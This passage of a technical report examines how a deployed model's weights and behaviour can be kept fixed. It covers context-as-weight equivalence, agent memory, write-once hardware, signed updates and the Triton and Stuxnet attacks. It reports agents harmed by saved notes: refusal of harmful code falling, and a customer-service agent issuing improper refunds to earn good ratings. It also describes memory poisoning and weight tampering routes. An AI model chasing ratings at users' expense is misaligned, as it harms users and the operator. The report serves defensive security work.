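If the same context moves a different token's list from (2, 0) to (2, 1), the block with context gives (4, 1), but the changed table applied to (2, 0) incorrectly gives (4, 0). This token needs its own weight change, with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). In general, ΔW depends on both the token and the context, so one prompt corresponds to a series of different weight changes.

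The theorem requires that a is not zero. Its simple form leaves out the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The full version includes it and needs a second correction, to a list of constants that the network adds after multiplying by the weights. In a 10-layer transformer that Dherin and colleagues trained on small regression problems, the outputs with the context matched the outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million.

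Llama and many other recent models have no such list of constants. Goldwaser, Munn, Dherin and colleagues extend the result to these models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) by placing the second correction elsewhere. They prompted Google's Gemma 3 model for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt, recomputed the weights for every token, and got the same forecast. With 16-bit numbers, the two versions at first agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a more numerically stable formula raised this to 100 per cent. Innocenti and Achour independently reached part of the extension in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025).

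None of this writes to the weights when the model runs normally. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the hardware never computes it. Someone monitoring the write-enable line of the weight store would see no writes, and the formal property would hold. But unchanged weights do not guarantee unchanged behaviour, because the context produces exactly the output that different weights would have produced.

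The result rests on simple algebra. If the input to a multiplication changes, one can always describe the effect as a change in the multiplier instead. So every context corresponds to some weight change, but the reverse may not hold, because there may be no text that makes the attention layer produce the a_C that a given weight change requires. The result therefore does not show that a prompt can do whatever retraining can. Goldwaser and colleagues add that the equivalence does not show that a transformer carries out such a learning procedure.

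### Saved notes

A prompt disappears when the conversation ends. Many agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) also save notes for later, such as a user's preferences or a method that worked. The program running the agent puts the relevant notes into the context of the next task.

Shao and colleagues measured how such notes affect a model whose weights do not change. They had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software repair tasks three times and summarise the strategies it had used. With these summaries in its context, the model refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

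They compared runs with notes to runs without them, so part of the fall may come from putting any long text about coding before the request. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave eight models notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or an eagerness to save money, and then set tasks where these traits should not have mattered. With these notes, the models passed degraded settings to their tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, against 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes, so the content of the notes mattered and not just their presence. The rates are not estimates for everyday use, because Dabas and colleagues had refined the benchmark to bring out the problem.

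A single saved note can be enough to make an agent unsafe. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and saved the experience. By round 60 its safety had collapsed without any attack, because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how routine, repeated summarising can also move notes gradually away from the facts.

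An instruction can reduce the effect. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose to 66.9 per cent, recovering about a quarter of the drop.

### Adapters and test-time training

Notes don't change the weight store, but adapters are part of it, so a machine that keeps adapters in ordinary memory fails the formal property, regardless of any question about behaviour. Locking the adapters too fixes this, and the operator loses only the convenience of swapping them quickly.

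No such remedy exists for test-time training, a family of methods in which the model keeps learning while it is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies it to long texts. An ordinary transformer uses all earlier tokens to process each new one, which gets slower as the text grows. The paper's model uses only a window of 8,000 tokens and stores what came before in its weights. It starts from its trained weights, predicts each token of the text, and corrects the weights by the same rule used in training. In practice, the program averages the corrections over about 1,000 tokens before applying them.

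The method does the same with text that the model writes. Each time the new tokens fill a batch, the program takes a training step on them, so the system's own output routinely changes its weights. With models of 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, Tandon and colleagues got results comparable to those of an ordinary transformer at 2.7 times the speed, so a designer might well want to use the method.

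Only part of the network has to be writable. Tandon and colleagues update one kind of layer in the last quarter of the blocks, and they put a fixed layer beside each updated one so that the model retains what it learned in training. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapt existing models instead of training new ones. In each small network they adapt, they overwrite the last of the three tables and freeze the other two. Hardware could keep the frozen tables in a locked store and the changing ones, known as fast weights, in ordinary memory. The formal property would then hold only for the frozen part.

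A designer could avoid this admission by calling the fast weights working memory, but it seems right to count them as part of the weight store. Feng and colleagues' fast weights start out as the trained weights of an existing model, and overwriting them can remove what training put there, which overwriting a cache entry can't do. The memory label still has some basis. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) calls the fast weights "test-time memory" and keeps them apart from the learned parameters, which stay fixed. Tandon and colleagues note that ordinary attention is a special case of a related form of test-time training, which makes the key-value cache and the fast weights look related. *Select-TTT* (2026) puts the boundary at memory systems that stay outside the parameters and look things up when the model answers.

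### When a reset is an answer

A defender of isolation can reply that all these changes are temporary, because erasing the conversation, the notes, the adapters and the fast weights returns the model to the state people tested. In the notation above, a reset replaces s with a known starting state s₀, and the output becomes F(W, s₀, x) again.

The reply is good, and it depends on isolation. If the processor could write to W, a restart might load altered weights and a reset would prove little. With a locked store, the operator can be certain that the weights are the same after every reset. The experiments on notes also support the reply. Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 hand-written histories of past cases. In more than 60 per cent of cases, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the company. Without the histories,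 no model did so. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports a similar test in which unsafe behaviour fell substantially once the notes were removed.

How much a reset has to cover depends on what the system uses.

| What changed the behaviour | What the reset has to do | How the change can return |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | Clear the key-value cache and stored text | A user sends the same text again |
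| Saved notes | Delete the notes and their backups | The agent reloads a copy that the reset missed |
| Retrieved documents | Clear any local copies | The agent fetches the same document again |
| Adapter | Unload it and clear its memory | The server loads the file again at startup |
| Fast weights | Restore the trained values from a locked copy | The model reads the same text again |

A restart clears only volatile memory, so notes in a database survive it, and attackers can exploit this. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), earlier work has shown that a single tool call can plant a lasting note, that web pages can contaminate an agent's notes just by being read, and that harmful entries can stay inactive until a later session. Normal behaviour after a restart therefore does not show that the notes are clean.

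The reset also has to be outside the processor's control. If software performs it, arbitrary code can skip it or change the stored copy of s₀ so that every reset restores the wrong state. A timer circuit that cuts the power and a starting state stored in locked memory would prevent both. For fast weights, the locked memory has to hold a complete second copy of the trained values, because Feng and colleagues' method overwrites the first.

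A reset also cannot undo earlier actions. The customer-service agent went from normal to unsafe within ten rounds, so it could issue many improper refunds before a nightly reset, and erasing its notes would not recover the money.

The most likely failure is that operators will choose not to erase all of an agent's notes, because the agent uses them to remember its users and reuse its past work. Operators will want to delete only the bad notes, which means judging each one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating an agent's memory as a security boundary of its own, with separate controls on what may write to it, how long entries last, when the agent may retrieve them and who can delete them. It also cautions that existing evidence does not establish how common these failures are in deployed systems.

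## AI hardware designed to keep weights from being rewritten

An ordinary accelerator computes with any weights a program puts in its memory, so isolating a deployed model's weights requires different hardware. One company has built a chip with the weights in its wiring. The other designs for this purpose are still proposals or draft standards, and are meant to prevent theft at least as much as alteration.

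### Taalas's HC1

In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas presented the HC1, a chip that runs only Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the running example. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, the weights sit in mask ROM that also does the arithmetic. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, told the magazine that a single transistor stores four bits and does the related multiplication. Taalas keeps the details of the circuit secret. The chip also has SRAM, a fast rewritable memory, which holds the key-value cache and any adapters.

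A chip factory makes the transistors first, then adds a stack of metal layers that wire them together. It prints each layer through a mask, a patterned plate that works like a stencil. In a common kind of mask ROM, a metal link makes a cell a 1 and a missing link makes it a 0, so the metal pattern stores the data. Taalas keeps most of the chip the same for every model and changes two metal layers. To install new weights, it has to redraw those two layers and have the factory make new chips.

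The base weights pass the arbitrary-code test because the chip computes directly from the ROM, and no program can alter the ROM's metal. The SRAM is the weak point because it could in principle hold other weights. How serious this is depends on the SRAM's size, which the transistor count roughly bounds. An SRAM cell normally needs six transistors per bit, so the HC1, with 53 billion transistors, could hold at most 1.1 GB of SRAM even if it contained nothing else. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that Taalas uses a 3-bit number format combined with some 6-bit parameters. At 3 bits per weight, a second copy of the model would take 3 GB and wouldn't fit.

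An adapter might well fit in the chip's adapter memory, and it can change the model's behavior without changing the ROM. Adapters have to reach the card through its host server, so a program on that server can presumably load one. An operator who wanted all the weights isolated would need a version of the chip without adapter support, or one with the adapter memory behind its own switch.

An intruder who controlled the server could also leave its ten HC1 cards idle and answer customers from an altered copy of the model on its two ordinary processors. heise online points out that a compressed Llama 3.1 8B will run even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, though very slowly. Customers would probably notice the drop in speed, because Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, while the fastest rival in heise online's comparison, a system from Cerebras, reached 1,936.

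Taalas put the weights in the wiring for that speed, not for security. An ordinary accelerator reads nearly all its weights from memory for every token. At 3 GB per token, producing 17,000 tokens per second for one user would require reading about 51 TB per second, while Microsoft's recent Maia 200 accelerator can read 7 TB per second. The HC1 avoids this traffic because each weight is already where the multiplication happens. The 17,000 figure comes from Taalas's own tests, but heise online got almost 16,000 from the company's public chatbot, so the figure is at least roughly right.

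The HC1 holds a compressed version of the 16-bit weights that Meta published, and Taalas concedes some loss of quality. Safety tests of Meta's release are therefore only indirect evidence about the chip, and someone has to test the compressed version before manufacturing makes it permanent.

### What a new model costs, and what AMD bought

Taalas told The Next Platform that it can go from a finished set of weights to working cards in two months. Paresh Kharya, its vice president of products, said training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip "in reasonable volumes". By that ratio, the owner of a model that cost $1 billion to train would pay $10 million for the customised chips.

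For the Llama example, the ratio implies a cost of about $29,000, a hundredth of the $2.9 million that Meta's 1.46 million hours of graphics-processor time would cost at an assumed $2 an hour. That seems far too little for two new masks and a batch of chips close to the largest size a factory can print. Kharya probably had much larger models in mind, but larger models need more chips, and each chip needs its own two masks because it holds a different part of the model. Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a model of 1 trillion weights would take 50 chips and 100 new masks. The claim may still be right for models that cost billions to train, but Taalas had not published a price when it announced the HC1, so nobody outside the company can check it.

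The chipmaker AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. Some early reports, such as Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*, described the deal as already complete. AMD completed it in November, for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock according to NDTV Profit's *AMD Jumps 4% From Day’s Lows Even As Peers Sink*. Up to $1.4 billion of this depends on conditions, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

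AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct graphics processors but has not said which products will contain it or when. The price is good evidence that a large manufacturer takes hardwired models seriously. It is weaker evidence that anyone will be able to buy a system with unchangeable weights, because AMD could use parts of the technology in chips whose weights can still be rewritten.

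### The secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure weight module, a device whose main purpose is security. It would hold a model's weights and do all the computing on them inside one sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure. Its circuits would perform only the operations that inference needs. It would have no general-purpose instructions, operating system or drivers, and would accept only a very small set of requests from outside.

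The memory on the chip is divided into a write-once store for the weights and a working area for everything that changes. A prompt would enter the working area. The arithmetic circuits would combine it with weights from the store, put their results back in the working area, and send the output from there. Fixed pathways connect the two parts, and their stated purpose is to prevent weight data from leaking into the working area. Data from the working area can't overwrite the weights because the store accepts only one write. A separate monitor would check for invalid operations and raise a fault if it detected one.

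The arbitrary-code test is harder to apply here than to a server, since the module has almost no ability to run arbitrary code. But it would still have firmware, and Gekker and colleagues say that secure firmware updates must be possible. Whether new firmware could write to the store a second time depends on the type of write-once memory, which they leave open. Some memories store a bit by permanently changing a tiny connection, which no firmware could reverse. Others are ordinary memory with a lock that is set after the first write. If firmware can clear the lock, the module fails the test.

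The module's tamper resistance makes the weights slightly less permanent because it includes zeroisation, the automatic erasure of secrets when the device detects an attack. The circuit could erase the weights themselves or only a key needed to read them. Either would make the model unusable, but the circuit can't replace the weights with different ones. After a false alarm, the operator would presumably lose that copy of the model.

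The module has a practical advantage over the HC1 because its weights go in after manufacture. The model's owner uses attestation to confirm that a module is genuine, then loads the weights. One chip design could serve many models, the factory would never handle the weights, and an operator with spare blank modules could install a new version without waiting for new masks.

No such module exists. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing one component, tamper resistance against state-backed attackers, would take 18 months to 4 years. They describe the complete module as "several years away from production readiness". It depends on unsolved research problems, including how to build an interface that limits how much a series of answers reveals about the weights.

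They also disclose commercial interests. Three of them, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories and governments, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. Irregular helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings, which placed the module eighth in importance. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure lists several recommendations that could bring these companies business, such as standards for audits and red-teaming (simulated attacks). The module isn't among these examples, though a new class of security hardware would need testing. The research institute RAND, where several of the other authors work, had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in the organisations affected.

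### Protecting the building instead of the chip

Until such modules exist, a designer can put ordinary accelerators in an unusually well-protected building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run trained models. Designers would divide each facility into strictly separated parts, use data diodes, and prove mathematically that the protocols between the parts behave as intended. The stated aims include protecting the integrity of the weights as well as their secrecy. RAND considers the facilities buildable today with proven technology, but it recommends beginning detailed design and prototyping, so they too are still proposals.

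The weights are much easier to protect if the facility does no training, because finished versions arrive from outside and routine operations there don't change them. The software is also fixed, but it can still contain a flaw that lets an intruder run other code, and proofs cover only the verified components. The facility would pass the arbitrary-code test only if its accelerators read their weights from memory that their own programs cannot write.

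*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which training continues. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024. It is meant to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The document is a first draft (version 0.1) from a non-profit task force that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

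The draft puts every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights into a "weight enclave", a closely guarded part of a network that has no outside connection. Inference runs there, and so do training and fine-tuning, which means that programs in the enclave have to be able to write weights. The draft therefore controls which programs run and who approves them:

- only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run in the enclave, and nobody may type in and run code interactively;
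- two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the group with the highest clearance;
- experiments that an AI model writes and carries out run on confined machines outside the enclave.

These guards are serious obstacles for an intruder, but they fail the arbitrary-code test because they only stop unapproved programs from starting. They would not restrain an approved program that an intruder had taken over. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) as a kind of insider threat, and note that this version has no measures specific to it.

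Many of the provisions in these designs concern copying only.

| Provision | Design | Against alteration | Against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once weight store | Module | Yes | No |
| Fixed pathways between weights and working memory | Module | Only if nothing can flow back into the store | Yes |
| Less detailed or deliberately noisy outputs | Module | No | Yes |
| Data diode | Inference data centre | Depends on its direction and where it ends | Depends on its direction |
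| Signed code only | Enclave | Yes, while the signed code has no exploitable flaw | Yes, on the same condition |
| Approval by two people | Enclave | Yes, for changes that go through the approval process | Yes, for copies that go through it |
| Limit on outgoing data rate | Enclave | No | Yes |
| Shielding against radio emissions | Enclave | No | Yes |

The data-rate limit restricts what leaves the enclave, so that stealing a large model would take too long. It does not protect against tampering, because it would not slow an incoming adapter at all. Which of the draft's building rules apply also depends on whether an organisation is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage. A laboratory could therefore describe its facility as built to the SL5 rules even if it had chosen them with only theft in mind.

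Protecting weights from theft helps with one kind of alteration, because an intruder who cannot copy the weights cannot redirect customers to an altered copy. Gekker and colleagues note that training on relatively few examples can remove a stolen model's safeguards. They also acknowledge that an attacker could train an imitation on a model's answers, which securing the weights does not prevent.

### Confidential computing on current accelerators

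Operators can already buy a weaker form of protection. Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot look into, with its memory encrypted. Its main purpose is secrecy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* divides the subject into keeping the user's data confidential and keeping the model confidential. (Pattern Labs is the former name of Irregular.)

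In outline, the developer would send the Llama server the 16 GB file in encrypted form. The server would start the serving program inside the trusted environment, and the hardware would sign a report of what it had loaded. The developer's key service would compare the report with the approved version and, if they matched, release the decryption key. The program would then decrypt the weights for use on the accelerator. NVIDIA says this protects the secrecy and integrity of a running workload from the host, meaning the machine's operating system and administrators.

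This blocks some of the people who could change the weights on an ordinary server, such as the cloud company's administrator, who can no longer read the memory or put chosen values in it. But authorised code can still write to the accelerator's memory. If the serving program accepts an update request like vLLM's, anyone able to send that request can change the model. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the program can also change it.

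An operator can do better by removing the update function before the program is measured. Customers could then use attestation to confirm that the approved program has no such function, whereas on an ordinary server they have only the operator's word. But attestation only provides evidence about the program and doesn't physically block writes, so a memory error in the program might still allow writes that aren't in its source code.

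Thiergart and colleagues point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on the trusted environment in the server's main processor. Someone who defeats the main processor's protection may therefore also defeat the accelerator's. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator controls access to its own memory, which would remove this dependence. Vendors of commercial products also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

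To prevent theft, the draft also proposes letting the accelerator run only a few large, fixed routines that someone has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. Presumably, the same method could verify that no routine writes to the addresses that hold the weights. This would make an ordinary accelerator fairly close to a locked one, at least while nothing else could run on it.

| Design | Where the weights are during inference | What can write there | Status |
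|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Mask ROM, with adapters in SRAM | Nothing can change the ROM; software can presumably load adapters | Built, as a demonstrator |
| Secure weight module | Write-once memory on the chip | The first installation, if the memory is physically write-once | Proposal, several years away |
| Secure inference data centre | Depends on the accelerators installed | Fixed software, unless the accelerators prevent it | Proposal, said to be buildable now |
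| Weight enclave | Accelerator memory | Signed code, including training programs | Draft standard |
| Confidential computing | Accelerator memory that the host cannot read | Authorised code | On sale |

### The price of weights that cannot change

The commercial case for fixed weights is speed and cost. Taalas promises data centres inference at a twentieth of the cost of graphics processors and a tenth of the power. The Next Platform adds that users grow attached to particular models, so a chip that runs one model for a long time may suit some users. OpenAI's customers, for example, complained when the company moved them from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

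The most advanced confidential-computing systems have dozens of components, by Gekker and colleagues' count, and an attacker who broke any one of them could expose the weights. A module with one small interface leaves much less to check and to attack. It might also be simple enough for engineers to verify its design formally, which is hardly practical for a general-purpose processor with billions of transistors.

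An operator of fixed hardware, however, cannot switch to a new model without new chips. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2026, shortly before the Taalas deal, that she still expected graphics processors to make up most of the AI chip market. Asianet Newsable reports that her reason was their flexibility in supporting newly developed models. heise online doubts that making new silicon for every model will pay at scale. Llama 3.1 8B was already more than a year and a half old when the HC1 appeared.

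Frequent replacement might be affordable if Taalas's figures are right. Suppose its claim that inference costs a twentieth of what it does on graphics processors is based on cards that stay in use for four years. An operator that replaced them every six months would buy eight sets instead of one. Even if hardware were the entire cost, inference would cost eight twentieths of what it does on graphics processors, a saving of 60 per cent. This calculation is favourable because it relies on the company's own claim and leaves out the labour of swapping the cards.

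Repairing a flawed model is the more serious difficulty. Suppose someone discovers a short phrase that reliably makes the Llama model explain how to break into a bank's computers. Once the developer has retrained the model, the operator of an ordinary server can load the new weights in minutes. An operator of HC1 cards would wait about two months for new cards, and every card in use would have the flaw until then. In the meantime, the operator could switch the service off or put a filter in front of the model, but the filter may miss variations of the phrase.

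It could also load a corrective adapter, which is probably the best of the quick repairs. But the adapter memory would have to stay writable, and an intruder could use it to make the model worse. An operator therefore has to decide in advance whether tampering or being stuck with a fault is the greater risk. It could reasonably worry more about tampering if people have tested the model for years in a narrow job. But most faults in a new general-purpose chatbot come to light after release, so giving up quick repairs seems unlikely to be the safer choice there.

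The tradeoff is different for the doorbell, which does one job, seldom needs an update, and has so few weights that they would take up very little mask ROM. The manufacturer would not have to secure an update channel for the network. But if the network failed to respond to children's voices, the manufacturer would have to replace every doorbell it had sold or leave the fault uncorrected.

Rewritable memory with a key switch on its write line would avoid much of this dilemma, because a technician could repair the weights on site without replacing the chip. If each server took ten minutes, updating 1,000 servers would take about 167 hours, which is roughly four working weeks for one person or less than a week for a team of five. Neither Taalas nor Gekker and colleagues chose this design. It requires separate memory for the weights, which ordinary accelerators lack, and a great deal of trust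 in whoever has the key.

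## Who can change the weights when the channel is opened

A key switch on the write line prevents anyone who breaks into the Llama server from altering its weights, but someone who breaks into the update station, the computer from which authorised people install new weights, may be able to alter them on every server. If the file on the station is bad, a technician who follows every rule will still carry it to all 1,000 machines. Isolation therefore means trusting the station, the cryptographic keys that approve a new version, and the people who handle both, instead of the processor.

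Relying on the station instead of the server is usually safer. The server takes input from strangers all day, while the station can be a plain machine in a locked room that does one job for a few hours a month. But the operator has to keep the station that isolated and simple. In two attacks on industrial plants, Triton and Stuxnet, the attackers got in through an engineering computer.

### From a training run to a locked store

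ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, divides an ordinary update into seven steps in a draft advisory, from building the file to recording the outcome. It counts models among the things that update systems deliver. On most devices software does nearly all of this unattended, but an isolated system needs people at several points. For the Llama server, a sound procedure could run like this:

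1. Build. The developer trains or retrains the model on machines that few people can change, and records which data and code went into the 16 GB file.
2. Test. A separate team tests that exact file, in the number format the server will use.
3. Sign. The developer computes the file's fingerprint, adds the model's name and a version number, and signs all three together on a machine with no network connection.
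4. Approve. Two people at the operator check the test results and authorise this fingerprint for these servers. Neither can do so alone.
5. Carry across. A technician takes the file to the update station on a blank drive, and the station to the server.
6. Verify. The station passes the file to a holding memory beside the weight store. A small chip that the server's processor cannot reprogram checks the signatures and the version number.
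7. Open. The technician turns the key while a colleague watches.
8. Write. The chip copies the file from the holding memory into the weight store.
9. Read back. A second device, which shares no software with the station, reads out the store and computes the fingerprint again.
10. Close and log. The technician turns the key back, removes it, and records the time, the fingerprint and the names of everyone involved.

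Steps 3 and 4 check different things. The 2017 public draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, finalised in May 2018) calls an update authentic if the device can verify its source and integrity, usually by checking the manufacturer's signature. Authorisation is permission to install the update, and usually comes from the owner. A new version of the model can be authentic even if the operator has not tested it with its own customers.

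The chip verifies the new version before writing it because it should never have to undo a bad write. NIST describes two ways to do this: the device can check the new version in working memory and then copy it over the old one, or it can load the new version into a spare region, check it there, and switch over. The second way needs another 16 GB of locked memory per server, but a power cut halfway through leaves the old model intact. In either case, the chip has to write the same bytes it checked, so the station must lose access to the holding memory before the check begins.

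The later steps don't help if the file was already compromised when the developer signed it. ENISA gives the example of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. Attackers got into its build environment and put malicious code into updates, which the company then signed and sent to its customers. A software company can guard against this by having a second team build the same source code on other machines and compare the results bit for bit. This is rarely affordable for weights because a second training run would cost as much as the first, and small differences in the order of the arithmetic would probably produce different weights anyway. A reviewer also can't spot tampering by reading 8 billion numbers. The developer has to rely on tight control of the training machines and on tests that may miss a fault that only a rare phrase triggers.

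### Two people, several keys

Requiring two people's approval protects against one dishonest or careless employee, and against an intruder who has stolen one person's credentials. Thiergart's task force also supports the rule because it doubts that private companies can vet their staff well enough to keep out agents of a hostile state. It leaves open whether governments will have to help. The task force wants cryptography or an approval system to enforce the rule, since a written policy can't stop anyone. The NIST text it builds on suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair doesn't always approve each other's requests.

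One cryptographic method splits a secret key K into two parts. The key's owner picks a random string A of the same length and computes

B = K XOR A

where XOR gives 1 for each position at which the two strings differ. One person keeps A and the other keeps B. Either part alone is a random string and gives away nothing about K, while the two together restore it. The weakness is that the whole key exists for a moment on whichever machine combines them, and malware there could copy it.

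The Update Framework, an open specification for securing software updates, lets each role have several separate keys and require a minimum number of signatures. If n people each hold one key and any k of them can approve an update, the group can lose n − k keys and still issue updates, and a thief would have to steal k keys to approve one.

| Rule | Keys the group can lose | Keys a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
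| 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. If an update needs two of the three keys, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ with p = 0.01, or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they won't be if all three people sign on the same station or keep their keys in the same safe.

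The Update Framework also gives different keys different powers. Root keys stay offline and do little except name the keys for the other roles. A second set signs the list of approved files. A third key regularly signs a dated statement identifying the latest list, so that nobody can pass off an old list as current. This key has to be online, which makes it the easiest to steal, but The Update Framework describes the risk from its theft as minimal because it can't approve a file.

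### Old versions

A signature check alone doesn't keep out old versions with known faults. If version 7 of a model has a dangerous flaw that version 8 fixes, an attacker can bring the flaw back by reinstalling version 7, whose signature is still valid.

The chip can block this by keeping a counter m of the highest version it has installed, and accepting a file only if

signature valid AND version > m

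The version number must be inside the signed data, or the attacker could relabel version 7 as version 9. The counter must be stored where neither the processor nor the station can reset it.

Sometimes the operator wants to go back to the old model because the new one turns out to be worse. NIST suggests that a device could allow this only when a person is physically present. The developer could instead check that going back is safe and then sign the old weights again as version 9. This is probably cleaner, because the counter never has to go down and the log records who decided.

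Someone who can sign one file could exploit the counter by giving that file the highest number the counter can hold, and the chip would then reject every genuine update. The Update Framework calls the equivalent attack on its own metadata a fast-forward attack. A chip that accepts only small increases in the number would limit the damage.

An isolated server also can't detect on its own that a newer version exists. If an attacker keeps supplying the station with last year's list, the servers stay on a faulty model with no visible sign of a problem. The dated statement helps because staff can see that it is old.

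### Lost and stolen keys

People who plan for theft of a signing key tend to overlook the risk of losing it. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* remarks in passing that an organisation is more likely to lose a signing key than to leak it. If the only key is lost, the chip will reject every future version of the weights, so the current version becomes as permanent as if it were in mask ROM, even though the store is rewritable.

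NIST allows an emergency route, a "secure local update", in which an authorised person's physical presence replaces the signature. The person can prove presence by pressing a dedicated button or moving a jumper, but not through a remote console, which malware could imitate. This route lets the operator recover from a lost signing key, but it also lets a rogue administrator in the server room install anything. An operator that wants to keep the route and guard against such an administrator would have to put a second lock on the button and give its key to someone else.

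Isolation helps most when the signing key is stolen. If a device updates itself over the internet, a thief with the signing key only has to get the device to download a file. With an isolated channel, the thief also needs someone to carry the file in and turn the physical key, so the signing key alone isn't enough to change the weights. Recovery is slower, though. The developer can use its root keys to name a replacement signing key, but each server keeps accepting the stolen one until a technician visits and installs the change.

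NIST notes that a device whose list of trusted keys can change is easier to recover after a key is stolen, but the list gives attackers something else to tamper with. According to The Update Framework, safe recovery is nearly impossible once thieves have enough of the root keys, and it is safest to assume they have already taken over the machines. This is too pessimistic for the isolated server, at least if the key switch stayed closed and an independent read-back still gives the right fingerprint. The operator would still have to replace the trusted keys by hand.

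### Triton

In 2017, attackers put malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan into a safety controller at an industrial plant. The controller was a Schneider Electric Tricon, which shuts a process down safely when something goes wrong. According to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the first US government report on the malware, nobody can program the controller while its four-position key switch is at RUN or REMOTE. The key at this plant was at PROGRAM.

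CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a later edition of that report, reconstructs the attack. The attackers first took over a computer on the safety network. Their script used the controller's programming protocol, which has no authentication, to add a small program. That program exploited an unknown flaw to gain the highest privileges, copied an implant into the working copy of the firmware, and made one network command trigger the implant. The script then overwrote the small program with one that did nothing.

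Once installed, the implant could read memory, write memory and run code with the key switch in any position, including RUN. Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, an article from an industrial security company, maintains that the attack would have failed if the key had been at RUN. This is compatible with CISA's account, because Dragos is describing the installation and CISA is describing what came after it. Turning the key back to RUN after the installation would have left the implant in place. Only a full reset would have removed it, which would have worked because the implant was in volatile memory and the attackers could not rewrite the chip that held the permanent copy of the firmware.

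The implant could write at RUN, which also shows that the firmware reads the switch's position and that the switch does not open the circuit itself. Even an unmodified controller does not block every write at RUN. It normally rejects outside changes to a program's variables, but Dragos notes that the control program can temporarily allow them.

A switch that physically opened the write circuit, as the NRC staff wanted in reactors, would have stopped the implant from making further changes to the firmware once the key was back at RUN, but it would not have prevented the installation, because the key was in the wrong position and the channel was open. According to ICS-CERT, many plants change so often that engineers regularly have to reprogram the safety system, so they tend to leave the key in the position that allows programming.

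ICS-CERT passes on Schneider Electric's advice to remove the key, lock it away, and show operators an alarm whenever the switch is set to PROGRAM. Dragos recommends programming such an alarm into the controller, but concedes that an intruder might disable it and that operators stop noticing alarms if there are too many. A weight store could do without such an alarm, because its switch could have a spring that closes the channel as soon as the technician lets go. At 1 GB per second, the technician would have to hold the switch for only 16 seconds to write 16 GB.

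The attacked controller regularly compared the firmware in memory with its permanent copy, which should have exposed the implant, so the attackers' program disabled that check. A device's report on its own memory is therefore poor evidence after an attack, so step 9 uses a separate reader. Later Triconex models check signatures, but CISA warns that the signing credentials are stored on the programming workstation, where an intruder could use them to sign a malicious update. For this reason, step 3 happens on a different machine from step 5.

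### Stuxnet

CISA counts Stuxnet among Triton's forerunners. Stuxnet, which security researchers found in 2010, targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's controllers had no connection to the internet. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers, partly on USB drives, until it reached machines with the Siemens software that engineers used to program those controllers. It then replaced a file that the software used to exchange programs with a controller. When an engineer connected to a controller of the right type, the altered file added code that changed the speed of the centrifuges. When the engineer read the program back to check it, the same file hid the added code.

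No switch on the controller would have prevented the attack, because engineers authorized to program the controller opened the channel themselves. An isolated AI system is exposed to the same attack, because the update station could alter a properly tested model just before writing it to the system.

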